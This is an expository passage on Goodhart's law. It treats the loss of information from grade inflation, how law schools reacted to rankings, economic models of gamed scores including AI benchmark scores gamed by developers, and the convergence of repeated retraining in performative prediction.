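The new wording drops Goodhart's "tend to" and covers far more cases. M3 remained an accurate count of deposits throughout the 1970s, but the inference from M3 to spending failed. Hoskin and Strathern blamed the measure itself. They also had different people in mind, since students and universities know the target and want to reach it.

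Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, wrote about the spread of audit through British universities, which by then faced national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. She pointed out that these audits examined an institution's provision for education more than the education itself. In her view, audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Staff who spend time producing evidence of good teaching have less time to teach. Her 2000 article *The Tyranny of Transparency* added that making an institution visible through indicators also hides whatever the indicators leave out.

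Following Hoskin, Strathern traced the practice back to universities' own examinations, so she did not present universities simply as victims. She pointed in particular to a 1792 proposal to mark every answer with a number so that examiners could name the best candidate. She wrote that measurement brought "a new morality of attainment", in a passage reproduced in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*. A number that records how well students did becomes a statement of how well they ought to do, which Hoskin called a confusion of "is" and "ought".

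Her example is the British upper-second-class degree, or 2:1, the second-highest of the four main honours classes. She argued that the more people expect a 2:1, the worse it distinguishes between individual students, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone cheating.

But gaming is also common. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI nearly thirty years after Strathern's paper, describes academics who tailor research topics to what they think journals want and managers who work on teaching indicators and student satisfaction results. Some of the academics do this to survive in a demanding system. This is evidence about behaviour, so it doesn't show how much information the measures have lost.

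### What a pass is worth in bits

Information theory provides a way to calculate the loss in Strathern's example. A result that had probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, so an outcome as likely as a coin landing heads conveys one bit, and a near-certain outcome conveys almost nothing. If a share p of candidates pass, the average information per candidate is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

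| Share who pass | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average bits per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

When 99 per cent of candidates pass, the exam has lost more than nine tenths of its information. Each fail is now very informative, but very few candidates fail.

The loss is the same if the improvement is real. Suppose marks follow a bell curve around an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 60, so half the students pass. Teaching then improves, and every student learns enough to gain 13 marks. About 90 per cent now pass. After a gain of 23 marks, about 99 per cent do. The students' order has not changed, so an employer who sees the marks can still rank nearly all of them, but one who sees only "pass" can hardly tell them apart.

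A test result carries less information when some candidates pass by gaming the test, even if the pass rate is the same. Suppose half the candidates meet the standard and all of them pass, while 80 per cent of the others pass by memorising likely questions. The pass rate is again 90 per cent, but a pass raises the chance that a candidate meets the standard from 50 per cent to only 56. On average, a result gives 0.11 bits of information about whether a candidate meets the standard, compared with 0.47 bits when 90 per cent meet it and only they pass. Outsiders can't distinguish the two situations from the pass rate alone, and they usually have little other evidence.

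A scale with more grades loses less information when results rise. If 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent of students get each of four degree classes, from highest to lowest, half have a 2:1 or better, and a student's class carries 1.72 bits of information on average. If the shares become 40, 50, 9 and 1 per cent, 90 per cent have a 2:1 or better, but the class still carries 1.41 bits because a first now separates students as a 2:1 used to. Employers can ask for a first instead, until most students have one. When every leading AI model scores near a benchmark's maximum, there is no higher grade left to separate them.

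How much this matters depends on what the measure is for. A driving test that 99 per cent of well-taught learners pass still works, because the public wants every driver to meet a minimum standard and does not need to rank them. Strathern's "ceases to be a good measure" is too strong for such a test, but it is right for a grade that people use to choose between candidates.

### Law schools and their rankings

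*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) is one of the best-known studies of how institutions respond to a public measure. It draws on interviews with administrators and teaching staff at American law schools about the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. "Reactivity" is the social science term for people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring them. The study is qualitative, so it is better evidence of how schools react than of how much the reaction distorts the ranking.

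One of the two mechanisms they identified is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of each school's score came from a survey of its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Nobody knows every law school well, so respondents may rely on last year's ranking. Suppose that reputation counts for 40 per cent of the score, the rest measures true quality, and respondents copy last year's score. If a school whose quality and score are both 50 improves to 60, its score rises to 56, then 58.4, then 59.4. The score lags but approaches the school's true quality. That may not happen if strong students and donors also follow the ranking, because a school that placed too low for a few years may then really become worse.

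The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one quantity. A ranking puts a school with a strong local mission and a school that trains academics on one list, and hides the differences between them that don't affect their scores.

Espeland and Sauder found that law schools shifted money towards what the ranking measured, that people's jobs changed, and that gaming spread. Schools picked out the components they could most easily control and set targets for the test scores and grades of the students they admitted. Where a ranking uses a median, an applicant one point below it hurts the school as much as one twenty points below, regardless of how well either would do as a lawyer.

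This behaviour had not settled almost a decade later. According to GSRA's *Engines of anxiety* (2016), an article on the pair's later book, *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association had tightened the reporting of graduates' jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder did not think this worried the schools. "It's a continual game," he said. The magazine improved a measure and the schools found new ways round it, which is the cycle described in the opening section. His remark doesn't show whether the ranking became more or less informative over those years. Finding out would take a measure of law school quality that the schools were not trying to influence.

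### Was Goodhart more pessimistic than Lucas?

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) calls Goodhart's law "somewhat more pessimistic" than the Lucas critique. In Steele's example, a government notices that sales of wedding rings predict births and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales stop predicting births. Steele argued that Lucas leaves forecasters a remedy, because they can build models that include people's likely reactions to the policy. Goodhart predicted that the relation would collapse and offered no such remedy.

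Steele suspected that Goodhart had overstated the point for effect, and Goodhart more or less agrees. In *Goodhart's law* he calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "limited empirical observation", without the deeper analysis behind Lucas's paper. Steele also quotes a more cautious sentence by Goodhart, that if policy changes there is "no guarantee" that past relations will continue exactly. Lucas made the stronger claim that such relations would shift systematically, so Goodhart is more pessimistic than Lucas mostly in the slogan.

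Even so, Lucas's remedy would not have restored the link to spending that had made M3 worth watching. Hacche's revised equation was a step toward that remedy, but Hacche still warned that 1972 and 1973 might be a poor guide to the future.

Goodhart agrees that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, written earlier as θ(λ), but he considers it more general in one respect. An authority that has set a target wants to show that the target has been met, so it may change its own behaviour, or ignore manipulation it has noticed, and then claim success. Lucas's policymaker has no such motive. The point applies to Strathern's example because British universities award their own degrees and can raise their share of 2:1s by marking more generously.

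It is unclear whether Goodhart's law or the Lucas critique came first. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* notes that Goodhart's law appears to be earlier, which is true of the published versions, but Lucas had a draft in 1973.

### No rate and no end state

Neither Goodhart nor Strathern specified how fast a measure decays or where the decay stops. Goodhart's phrase "tend to collapse" fits both the M3 equation, which failed in the first quarter after the reform, and a degree class that loses its meaning over decades. Hacche thought the demand for money might become stable again. Strathern wrote of the "runaway character" of assessment, which sounds more like drift, but she gave no reason why it could not stop. Goodhart later worked with Christopher Hennessy on a formal model of a gamed score.

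The exam example shows how much the missing part matters. Suppose half the candidates pass today. If the share who fail halves every five years, the result carries 0.81 bits after five years, 0.54 after ten and 0.34 after fifteen, and keeps falling towards zero. If the share who fail drops to 20 per cent and stays there, because the remaining candidates find the work too hard or not worth the effort, the result continues to carry 0.72 bits. Both paths fit Strathern's sentence about the 2:1. An examiner who raised the pass mark every year so that half the candidates always failed would keep the result at a full bit, but passes from different years would not be comparable.

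## How much information a gamed score keeps in equilibrium

As in the opening section's three-model example, gaming can spoil a ranking only if it raises some scores more than others. Economists have modeled this effect to work out how much information is lost and when the loss stops growing, which Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences don't address.

### A score with two ingredients

A toy model is enough to show the main effect:

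score = quality + γ × gaming ability.

Gaming ability measures how easily a developer can raise its score without improving its model. It covers skill, money and lack of scruples. The stakes, γ, are what one more point is worth to the developer. Suppose it costs a developer with gaming ability g an amount d²/(2g) to add d points by gaming. One more point then costs about d/g and is worth γ, so the developer stops at d = γg.

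Suppose γ is 2 and two models have quality 50 and 53. If both developers have a gaming ability of 5, the scores are 60 and 63, and the better model still leads by 3 points. If the weaker model's developer instead has an ability of 8, the scores are 66 and 63, and the weaker model ranks first.

To measure the loss over many developers, set the variance of quality to 1 and let τ² be the variance of gaming ability. If the two are unrelated, the score has variance 1 + γ²τ², and its covariance with quality is 1. Therefore

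correlation between score and quality = 1/√(1 + γ²τ²).

The average amount of gaming does not appear in this formula. Only differences in gaming ability matter, multiplied by the stakes.

| γτ | Correlation with quality | Share of score variance due to quality | Chance that the higher of two scorers is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |

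The last column assumes normal distributions. At γτ = 3, choosing by score finds the better model only slightly more often than a coin toss, which would find it 50 per cent of the time.

If the stakes (γ) and the spread of gaming ability (τ) stay fixed, so does the loss of information. The correlation keeps falling only if γτ keeps growing. If γτ starts at 1 and doubles every year, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.45, 0.24 and then 0.12. γτ could grow because more money rides on the score, or because some developers master new gaming techniques before others. If a technique eventually spreads to everyone, τ falls again and the ranking recovers, although scores stay inflated.

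### Effort that observers expect

The case with τ = 0 resembles the model of careers in Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the talent, and employers set next year's wage by their estimate of it. The manager therefore has a reason to work hard to look talented. But employers can work out how much effort a manager in that position will make, and they subtract it from output when they estimate talent.

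Suppose employers expect a manager's effort to add 5 to output, and they see an output of 60. They attribute the other 55 to talent and luck. If the manager had made no effort, output would have been 55 and they would have attributed only 50 to talent and luck. The manager therefore has to make the expected effort to avoid being underrated, even though it doesn't fool the employers, a situation Holmström compared to a rat race.

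The effort depends on how much employers still have to learn. If they learn as much from one year's output as they knew at the start, an extra unit in the first year raises the next wage by half a unit, and an extra unit in the tenth year raises it by one eleventh, so effort made to impress them dies away. But if talent itself keeps changing, employers never finish learning, and effort settles at a constant level above zero. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the mathematics and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

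Effort in Holmström's model is real work, so the employer benefits from it, but the inference about talent would be the same if the effort were pure gaming. The market can subtract expected effort from output because everyone knows how much the manager dislikes effort.

### When readers trust the score less

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in their "natural action" (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and in their ability to game. An observer sees only the combined result. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

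In the toy model the stakes were a given number. In practice they depend partly on readers, because a developer gains little from a score that readers don't believe. We can write γ = s × b. Here b is the weight readers put on the score, or how far their estimate of quality rises when the score rises by one point, and s is what a one-point rise in that estimate is worth to the developer. The best weight for a reader is the slope of a regression of quality on scores, 1/(1 + s²b²τ²). More gaming lowers this weight, and a lower weight discourages gaming. The two balance when

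b = 1/(1 + s²b²τ²).

| sτ | Weight b in equilibrium | Correlation in equilibrium | Correlation if readers keep b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The correlation falls much more slowly as stakes rise because readers grow to distrust the score. When stakes are already high, another tenfold increase roughly halves the equilibrium correlation, but the same increase would cut it to a tenth if readers kept taking scores at face value. The correlation never reaches zero at any finite stakes, because if readers ignored the score completely, nobody would game it, and it would then be a perfect guide that readers would have reason to use.

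Frankel and Kartik describe how showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed, and the table also helps explain why. Suppose a developer cares equally about each reader's opinion, and a score with sτ = 1 goes from one reader to ten. Then sτ rises to 10, and the correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.45 for the original reader too.

An equilibrium can be nearly uninformative when the weakest are the best at gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the example of online sellers, since one who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. Suppose that each missing point of quality comes, almost exactly, with one more point of gaming ability, and that the stakes, s, are 0.25. If readers give the score a weight of 2, gaming closes half of every gap in quality, and the weight of 2 restores the gaps.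 If s is slightly above 0.25, gaming closes slightly more than half. Readers then need a higher weight, which encourages more gaming and closes the gaps further. The only equilibrium is at a weight of about 4, where all scores are nearly the same. So whether gaming ability rises or falls with quality can matter as much as the stakes.

Readers may also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. Suppose gaming ability is unrelated to quality, and readers start with a weight of 1 and refit it after every round of gaming. With sτ = 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. With sτ = 3, it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13, although 0.40 is an equilibrium. In this model, the switch from settling to cycling comes at sτ = 2.

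### Why it pays to use the score less than the data justify

When sτ = 1, a weight of 0.68 is the best response to the scores it produces, although a different weight would give more accurate estimates. In performative prediction, this makes it a stable point but not the performative optimum. The table gives the mean squared error of a reader's estimates at different weights, after subtracting average gaming. A reader who knows only the average quality has an error of 1.

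| Weight on the score | Correlation of score with quality | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (equilibrium) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

At a weight of 0, the scores are perfect but nobody uses them. At a weight of 1, readers believe the scores entirely, and gaming makes their estimates as bad as if there were no scores. The best weight, 0.59, is below the equilibrium weight. Developers game less at 0.59, so the scores are more informative, and a reader looking at them would prefer a weight of 0.74. Staying at 0.59 reduces accuracy by about 0.03, but the milder gaming increases it by about 0.06.

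Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below the equilibrium weight for any stakes in their model. Lowering the weight slightly from its best-fitting value does almost no harm, because the error is flat at its minimum, but it also reduces gaming, which brings a benefit proportional to the reduction. When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the best weight is between 79 and 100 per cent of the equilibrium weight, and the percentage falls as the stakes rise.

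To gain from this, a reader has to commit to the rule in advance and be able to influence how much people game. Once the scores are in, the gaming is over and the reader is tempted to switch to 0.74. Developers who foresee the switch will game accordingly, and the weight drifts back to 0.68. A search engine that dominates its market may be able to gain by committing, since websites adapt to its rule. If one bank among hundreds underuses credit scores, borrowers game as much as before, and the bank makes worse loans than its competitors. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect that more competition among colleges would make admissions by test score less accurate.

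A publisher of scores controls the formula but not what readers do with it. Shrinking a single score achieves nothing, because readers can multiply it back up. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, shows that a publisher who combines several measures into one score can do better by underweighting some measures to discourage gaming and overweighting others to keep the total right on average. Readers see only the total, so they cannot undo the adjustment.

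In one of Ball's examples, two measures are equally accurate when nobody games, but gaming ability varies twice as much on measure 2. Without gaming, the best weights are 0.33 each. Readers who see both measures end up using 0.34 and 0.28 in equilibrium. A publisher who releases only a total should use 0.35 and 0.27, though anyone who saw the resulting measures separately would prefer 0.33 and 0.29. The publisher's weights reduce the mean squared error by less than 1 per cent. Letting readers commit to their own rule would also reduce it by less than 1 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent in the example with one measure. Ball also finds that higher stakes always reduce accuracy in equilibrium if gaming ability varies on every measure, which may matter more in practice.

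The advice to underuse a score assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the reader, but it can be valuable. A student who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for university exams. Frankel and Kartik allow the reader to care about a mixture of natural action and gaming ability. With s = 1, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the reader wants, the reader does better by relying on the score more than in equilibrium.

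### When a published formula has to change

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) ask which parts of a statistical relation change after an authority starts to use it. They consider a statistician who fits a formula to data from people who had no reason to game it, then publishes the formula. New people see the formula and game it at a cost that the statistician knows.

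Suppose the clean data give a prediction of 10 + 2x, and raising x by an amount a costs 2a². Each unit added to x raises the prediction by 2, so everyone adds 0.5, and every prediction is 1 too high. Lowering the intercept from 10 to 9 corrects every prediction without changing the slope.

If the cost of gaming depends on the proportion by which someone inflates x, people with a large x inflate it by more, so the slope has to fall. With a cost of 2a²/x, it falls to 1.46. People respond by inflating x by 37 per cent, and 1.46 × 1.37 brings the effective slope back to 2.

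Hennessy and Goodhart turn this into a general method. For each candidate formula, the statistician calculates how people in the clean data would have gamed it, replaces their data with the gamed version, and measures the formula's error. The formula with the smallest error already accounts for how people would game it. This is close to what Lucas recommended, because it uses people's incentives to work out what relation will hold under a new rule.

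The predictions are then as good as if nobody gamed, but people still do. In the example with the intercept, each person spends 0.5 on gaming that gains them nothing, because the formula already allows for it. Anyone who stopped while the others continued would get a prediction that was too low. The statistician doesn't bear these costs, so has no reason to reduce them by choosing a formula with smaller coefficients. Averaging several formulas also reduces the cost of gaming. If two formulas are equally costly to game but use entirely different variables, their average costs half as much to game.

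Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, apply similar reasoning to lenders. A borrower's chance of repaying depends on a + bx, where x might measure the size of the borrower's assets relative to debts. The lender estimates a and b from clean data and publishes them, and later borrowers inflate x to get a lower interest rate. If the lender then re-estimates the formula on the new borrowers, the coefficients stay the same only if b = 0, meaning x never predicted repayment. If b is above zero, at least one of the intercept and the slope must fall, though the other may rise. In some of their simulations the slope rose while the intercept fell, partly because borrowers with weak finances have more to gain from gaming and so narrow the gap in x between themselves and stronger borrowers.

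The equilibrium, or Nash, formula is the one that best fits data from borrowers who are responding to it. Gamba and Hennessy show that if b is above zero, its intercept or slope is lower than in the clean data, and its slope is never zero. A slope of zero would remove all reason to game, and x would then predict repayment again. Goodhart's "collapse" is therefore too strong a word here, because the formula shifts but x keeps some of its predictive value.

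Sometimes x keeps all of its information even when everyone games it. Suppose b = 0.25 and borrowers can either inflate x by 0.2 or leave it alone. If inflating x costs little enough that everyone does it, every credit score rises by 0.05, and lowering the intercept by 0.05 restores full accuracy. The lender finds this formula after one round of re-estimation. In this setting, underusing x can be the wrong policy. If b is large, most borrowers will game anyway, and the lender does better with a slope steeper than b, which pushes the rest to game too and lets the lender subtract the same amount from everyone. If b is small, a flatter slope is better because it discourages nearly everyone from gaming. When borrowers can choose how much to inflate x, at a cost that grows with the square of the amount, the best formula the lender can commit to is almost identical to the equilibrium one.

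Frankel and Kartik's advice depends on how, and how much, people game. It applies best when nothing limits the amount of gaming and people differ widely in their ability. Where scores have a maximum, as in Strathern's example of the 2:1, pushing everyone to game would bunch them at the top.

### What readers need to know

Readers of a real score seldom know the stakes, how much effort or money gaming takes, or how widely gaming ability varies. These economists mostly assume that readers know these things, so their results could be too optimistic.

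How much this matters depends on what readers use the score for. A buyer who only wants the best model can take the top scorer without knowing anything about gaming. The correlation of 1/√(1 + γ²τ²) depends on what developers do, and once the scores are in, the buyer's ignorance doesn't change it. The hospital in the opening section requires a minimum quality, so it needs to know the average amount of gaming. If it expects 10 points of inflation and the true figure is 20, it will accept models up to 10 points below its minimum.

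The objection applies most strongly to the models of Holmström and of Hennessy and Goodhart, where readers can subtract exactly the right amount from each score. In the models of Ball and of Frankel and Kartik, readers know how widely gaming ability varies but not who has more of it, and that ignorance causes the loss of information.

Underestimating gaming does more harm before the scores come in than after, because readers who put too much weight on the score encourage more gaming. With sτ = 10, the correlation is 0.45 if readers discount correctly and 0.10 if they believe every score. So if real readers are credulous, more information is lost than the equilibrium models predict.

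Some of the missing knowledge can be acquired. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes a method for finding the agents most willing to game, such as health insurers that exaggerate how ill their customers are. The method gives each agent its own level of aversion to gaming and assumes that the rewards and basic costs are the same for all. This is difficult because insurers' customers also differ in how ill they really are. If such a method could explain three quarters of the variance in gaming ability, the unexplained τ would halve. If γτ were 3 to begin with, the correlation between the adjusted score and quality would rise from 0.32 to 0.55.

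Some field evidence also suggests that readers can learn enough to benefit. Ball cites an experiment in which researchers estimated the parameters of a model much like his, and a rule that allowed for gaming performed better than one that ignored it. He is less certain about the effects of keeping the formula secret. Secrecy may discourage everyone equally from gaming, which would help. But if people form different beliefs about the formula, they will game it to different degrees, and the score may become less accurate.

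Lenders eventually see who repaid, so they can compare old scores with outcomes and re-estimate the formula without knowing how hard the score is to game. Many other people who use scores never observe quality directly and cannot do this.

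## Performative prediction: when repeated retraining settles

In machine learning, retraining means repeatedly refitting a model to data that people produced under the previous one, as when a lender re-estimates a credit formula on borrowers who have already adapted to it. Companies do this routinely because their data drift for many reasons. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when the model itself causes the drift. Retraining settles if people react mildly enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise it can oscillate or diverge.

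### A population that depends on the model

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. In a credit model, θ includes the weights on income and on the number of existing loans. Each case z consists of a person's features x, such as income, and an outcome y, such as whether the person repaid. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Ordinary training searches for the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed population.

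Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed population with a reaction map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. It extends Simon's rule R(P) from the election example by taking a model as input instead of a single forecast and returning a population instead of a single vote share. Features and outcomes can both change in response to the model. An applicant may close a credit card before applying, and a borrower whom the model rates as risky may default because the bank charged a higher interest rate.

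A model's performative risk is its average loss on the population that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Since θ appears twice, there are two ways to define the best model:

- A stable point, θ_PS, has the lowest average loss on D(θ_PS). To test for one, hold the population still and compare all models on it.
- A performative optimum, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk. Here each model faces the population that it would itself bring about.

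Retraining applies the rule θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)), where G(θ) is the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ). A stable point is a fixed point of G, so retraining from it returns the same model.

A company can check whether its model is stable by collecting new data, refitting and seeing whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data people produce under a stable model never give its owner a reason to doubt it. The same check can't identify an optimum, since data collected under one model don't show how people would react to another.

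### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins that carry a mark X, either +1 or −1. The forecaster chooses θ and predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θX. The actual chance is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is how far the mark alone tilts the coin and ε is how strongly the prediction adds to that tilt. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The table covers coins marked +1, and the figures for −1 are the mirror image.

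| θ | How the forecaster gets it | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ignoring the reaction | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | Retraining once | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 0.25 | Retraining until it settles | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 | Minimizing performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

A forecaster who fits θ to the coins before publishing any predictions gets 0.2. This value is correct until it is published, which tilts the coins further, so that they come up heads 74 per cent of the time. Refitting after each publication gives 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. Each new value is μ plus ε times the old one, so the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the solution of θ = μ + εθ. At this stable point, the predictions remain exactly right after they are published.

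The mean squared error is 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. At this optimum, the forecaster announces an 83.3 per cent chance of heads, but the coin comes up heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it pushes the coin further from 50:50, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways to lower the error learning and steering. If the forecaster moves from 0.25 to 0.333, the error on the existing coins rises by 0.0069, but the coins then tilt further, which lowers the error by 0.0111. Only the performative optimum reflects the gain from steering.

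If predictions instead push the coin back towards 50:50, with ε = −0.2, retraining gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168, 0.1664 and approaches 0.167, alternating above and below it. The optimum is 0.143, so the forecaster does best to understate the tilt.

### The convergence theorem

The coin settles because each round of refitting cuts the distance to 0.25 to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues proved that something similar happens whenever a model meets three conditions:

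- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. If we plot the average loss against θ, we get a bowl that curves at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2 everywhere. This gives every population one clearly best model.
- The loss is β-smooth. The slope of the bowl at a given θ changes by at most β when a case moves by one unit, and by at most β when θ does. A small change in the data therefore exerts only a small pull on the model.
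- The reaction map is ε-sensitive. If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they bring about differ by at most εd. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the cases in one population would have to move to turn it into the other.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. With bars for distance,

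‖θ(t) − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × ‖θ(0) − θ_PS‖.

Researchers call this a linear rate, meaning that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. Cutting the distance to a thousandth of its starting value takes at most five rounds if the factor is 0.2, ten if it is 0.5, and 66 if it is 0.9.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, that are a distance d apart.

1. By sensitivity, the populations D(θ) and D(θ′) differ by at most εd.
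2. The model G(θ′) fits D(θ′) best, so it sits at the bottom of that population's bowl, where the slope is zero.
3. Keep the model at G(θ′) but switch the population to D(θ). By smoothness, the slope is now at most β × εd.
4. By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. So the bottom of the new bowl, G(θ), is at most εβd/γ away from G(θ′).

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, there can't be two stable points, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Each step from one model to the next is also at most εβ/γ times as long as the step before, so the sequence converges to the stable point. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's, also gives a way to reach the fixed point.

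In the coin example, the marks never change, so we count only changes in the outcome. Both γ and β are then 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.2.

The theorem assumes that the company sees the whole population in every round. If it sees only a sample, retraining settles near the stable point rather than exactly on it, and Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee this only for ε < γ/2β. The sample size in their proof grows like (1/εr)^m, where r is the desired precision and m is the number of quantities recorded about each person. If εr is 0.1 and m is 11, that is about 100 billion people per round, ignoring constants, so the guarantee has little practical use for a bank.

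### Cycles and runaway models

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is squared error, θ is a single forecast, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. Here γ = β, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and never settles, because no stable point exists. With ε = 1.1, there is a stable point at −10, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.1, 3.31 and keeps moving away from it, which is drift in the opening section's sense.

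Their next example has a jump in the reaction. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½, and 0 if it is ½ or more. A forecaster who starts at 1 sees an outcome of 0, refits to 0, sees an outcome of 1, and keeps alternating. The loss is as well-behaved as before, but no finite ε describes the reaction, since even a tiny move in the forecast, such as from 0.499 to 0.5, can change the outcome by a whole unit. No forecast is stable, although ½ is the performative optimum. The school counsellors' cut-offs in the opening section can cause such a jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students just below the cut-off were much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

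When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can cycle no matter how weakly the outcome reacts to the model. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is 0.01 × θ, and the loss is y × θ. Starting from θ = 0.1, the outcome is 0.001, so the loss is 0.001 × θ, which is lowest at θ = −1. The outcome then becomes −0.01, and the loss −0.01 × θ is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although 0 is a stable point. The loss is linear in θ, so any nonzero slope, however small, puts the best model at one end of the range.

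Adding a penalty for extreme models fixes this. If the loss is y × θ + 0.05θ², then γ = 0.1, and each refit multiplies θ by −0.1. Starting from θ = 1, retraining gives −0.1, then 0.01, and settles at 0.

### Applicants who adapt to a credit model

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who change their features to get a better result. A bank publishes a model, and an applicant with features x picks new features x′ that maximize

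u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

where u is what the applicant gains from the bank's prediction and c is the cost of the change. D(θ) is then the original set of applicants with x′ in place of x. The outcomes stay the same, so the changes are pure gaming. The performative optimum is the model that a bank would choose if it could foresee the gaming and commit to the model in advance, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is also what Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician looks for by simulating how people would game each candidate formula.

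Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of this kind, using public data on 18,357 loan applicants, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. The bank predicted default from ten features by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with a small penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex. Applicants could change three features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. The simulated applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but changing a feature reduced their utility by an amount that grew with the square of the change. Each of these features, with weight θ, therefore moves from x to x − εθ. If the bank puts a weight of 0.5 on open credit lines and ε is 0.1, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.05 standard deviations.

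Two models that differ by d lead to features that differ by at most εd, so ε, which measures how easy gaming is, is also the sensitivity. The theorem covered no ε above about 0.027, and of the values Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 met the condition. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, it settled near the performative optimum for a small ε and oscillated for a large one.

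They also tried adjusting the model by one small step per round instead of refitting it completely. This method still settled for small values of ε, although none of the values they tried met the stricter condition under which they had proved it would settle. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, at least here, and retraining may settle even in a population that fails them.

In this simulation everyone shifts a feature by the same amount, so no information is lost, as in the previous section's model when gaming ability doesn't vary. A bank that knew ε and its own last model could undo the shift exactly. Retraining still diverged at large values of ε, because the bank keeps refitting to shifts that its own previous model caused. This problem is separate from the loss of information when some people game more than others.

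### Neural networks

The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss has many dips when plotted against the parameters instead of forming one bowl. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by assuming that people react to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. Common losses such as the squared error do form a bowl when plotted against the prediction. The assumption is also more realistic, because few loan applicants know the weights inside a bank's model.

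Their condition for convergence is √(Cε) × M/γ < 1. Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M is its steepest slope, and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become than in the original population. The sensitivity ε now limits how far populations differ in χ² divergence, a stricter measure that compares how often each kind of case occurs. For neural networks the left-hand side has to stay below ½, and retraining then settles near a stable point, at a distance that depends on how well the network can represent the best predictions.

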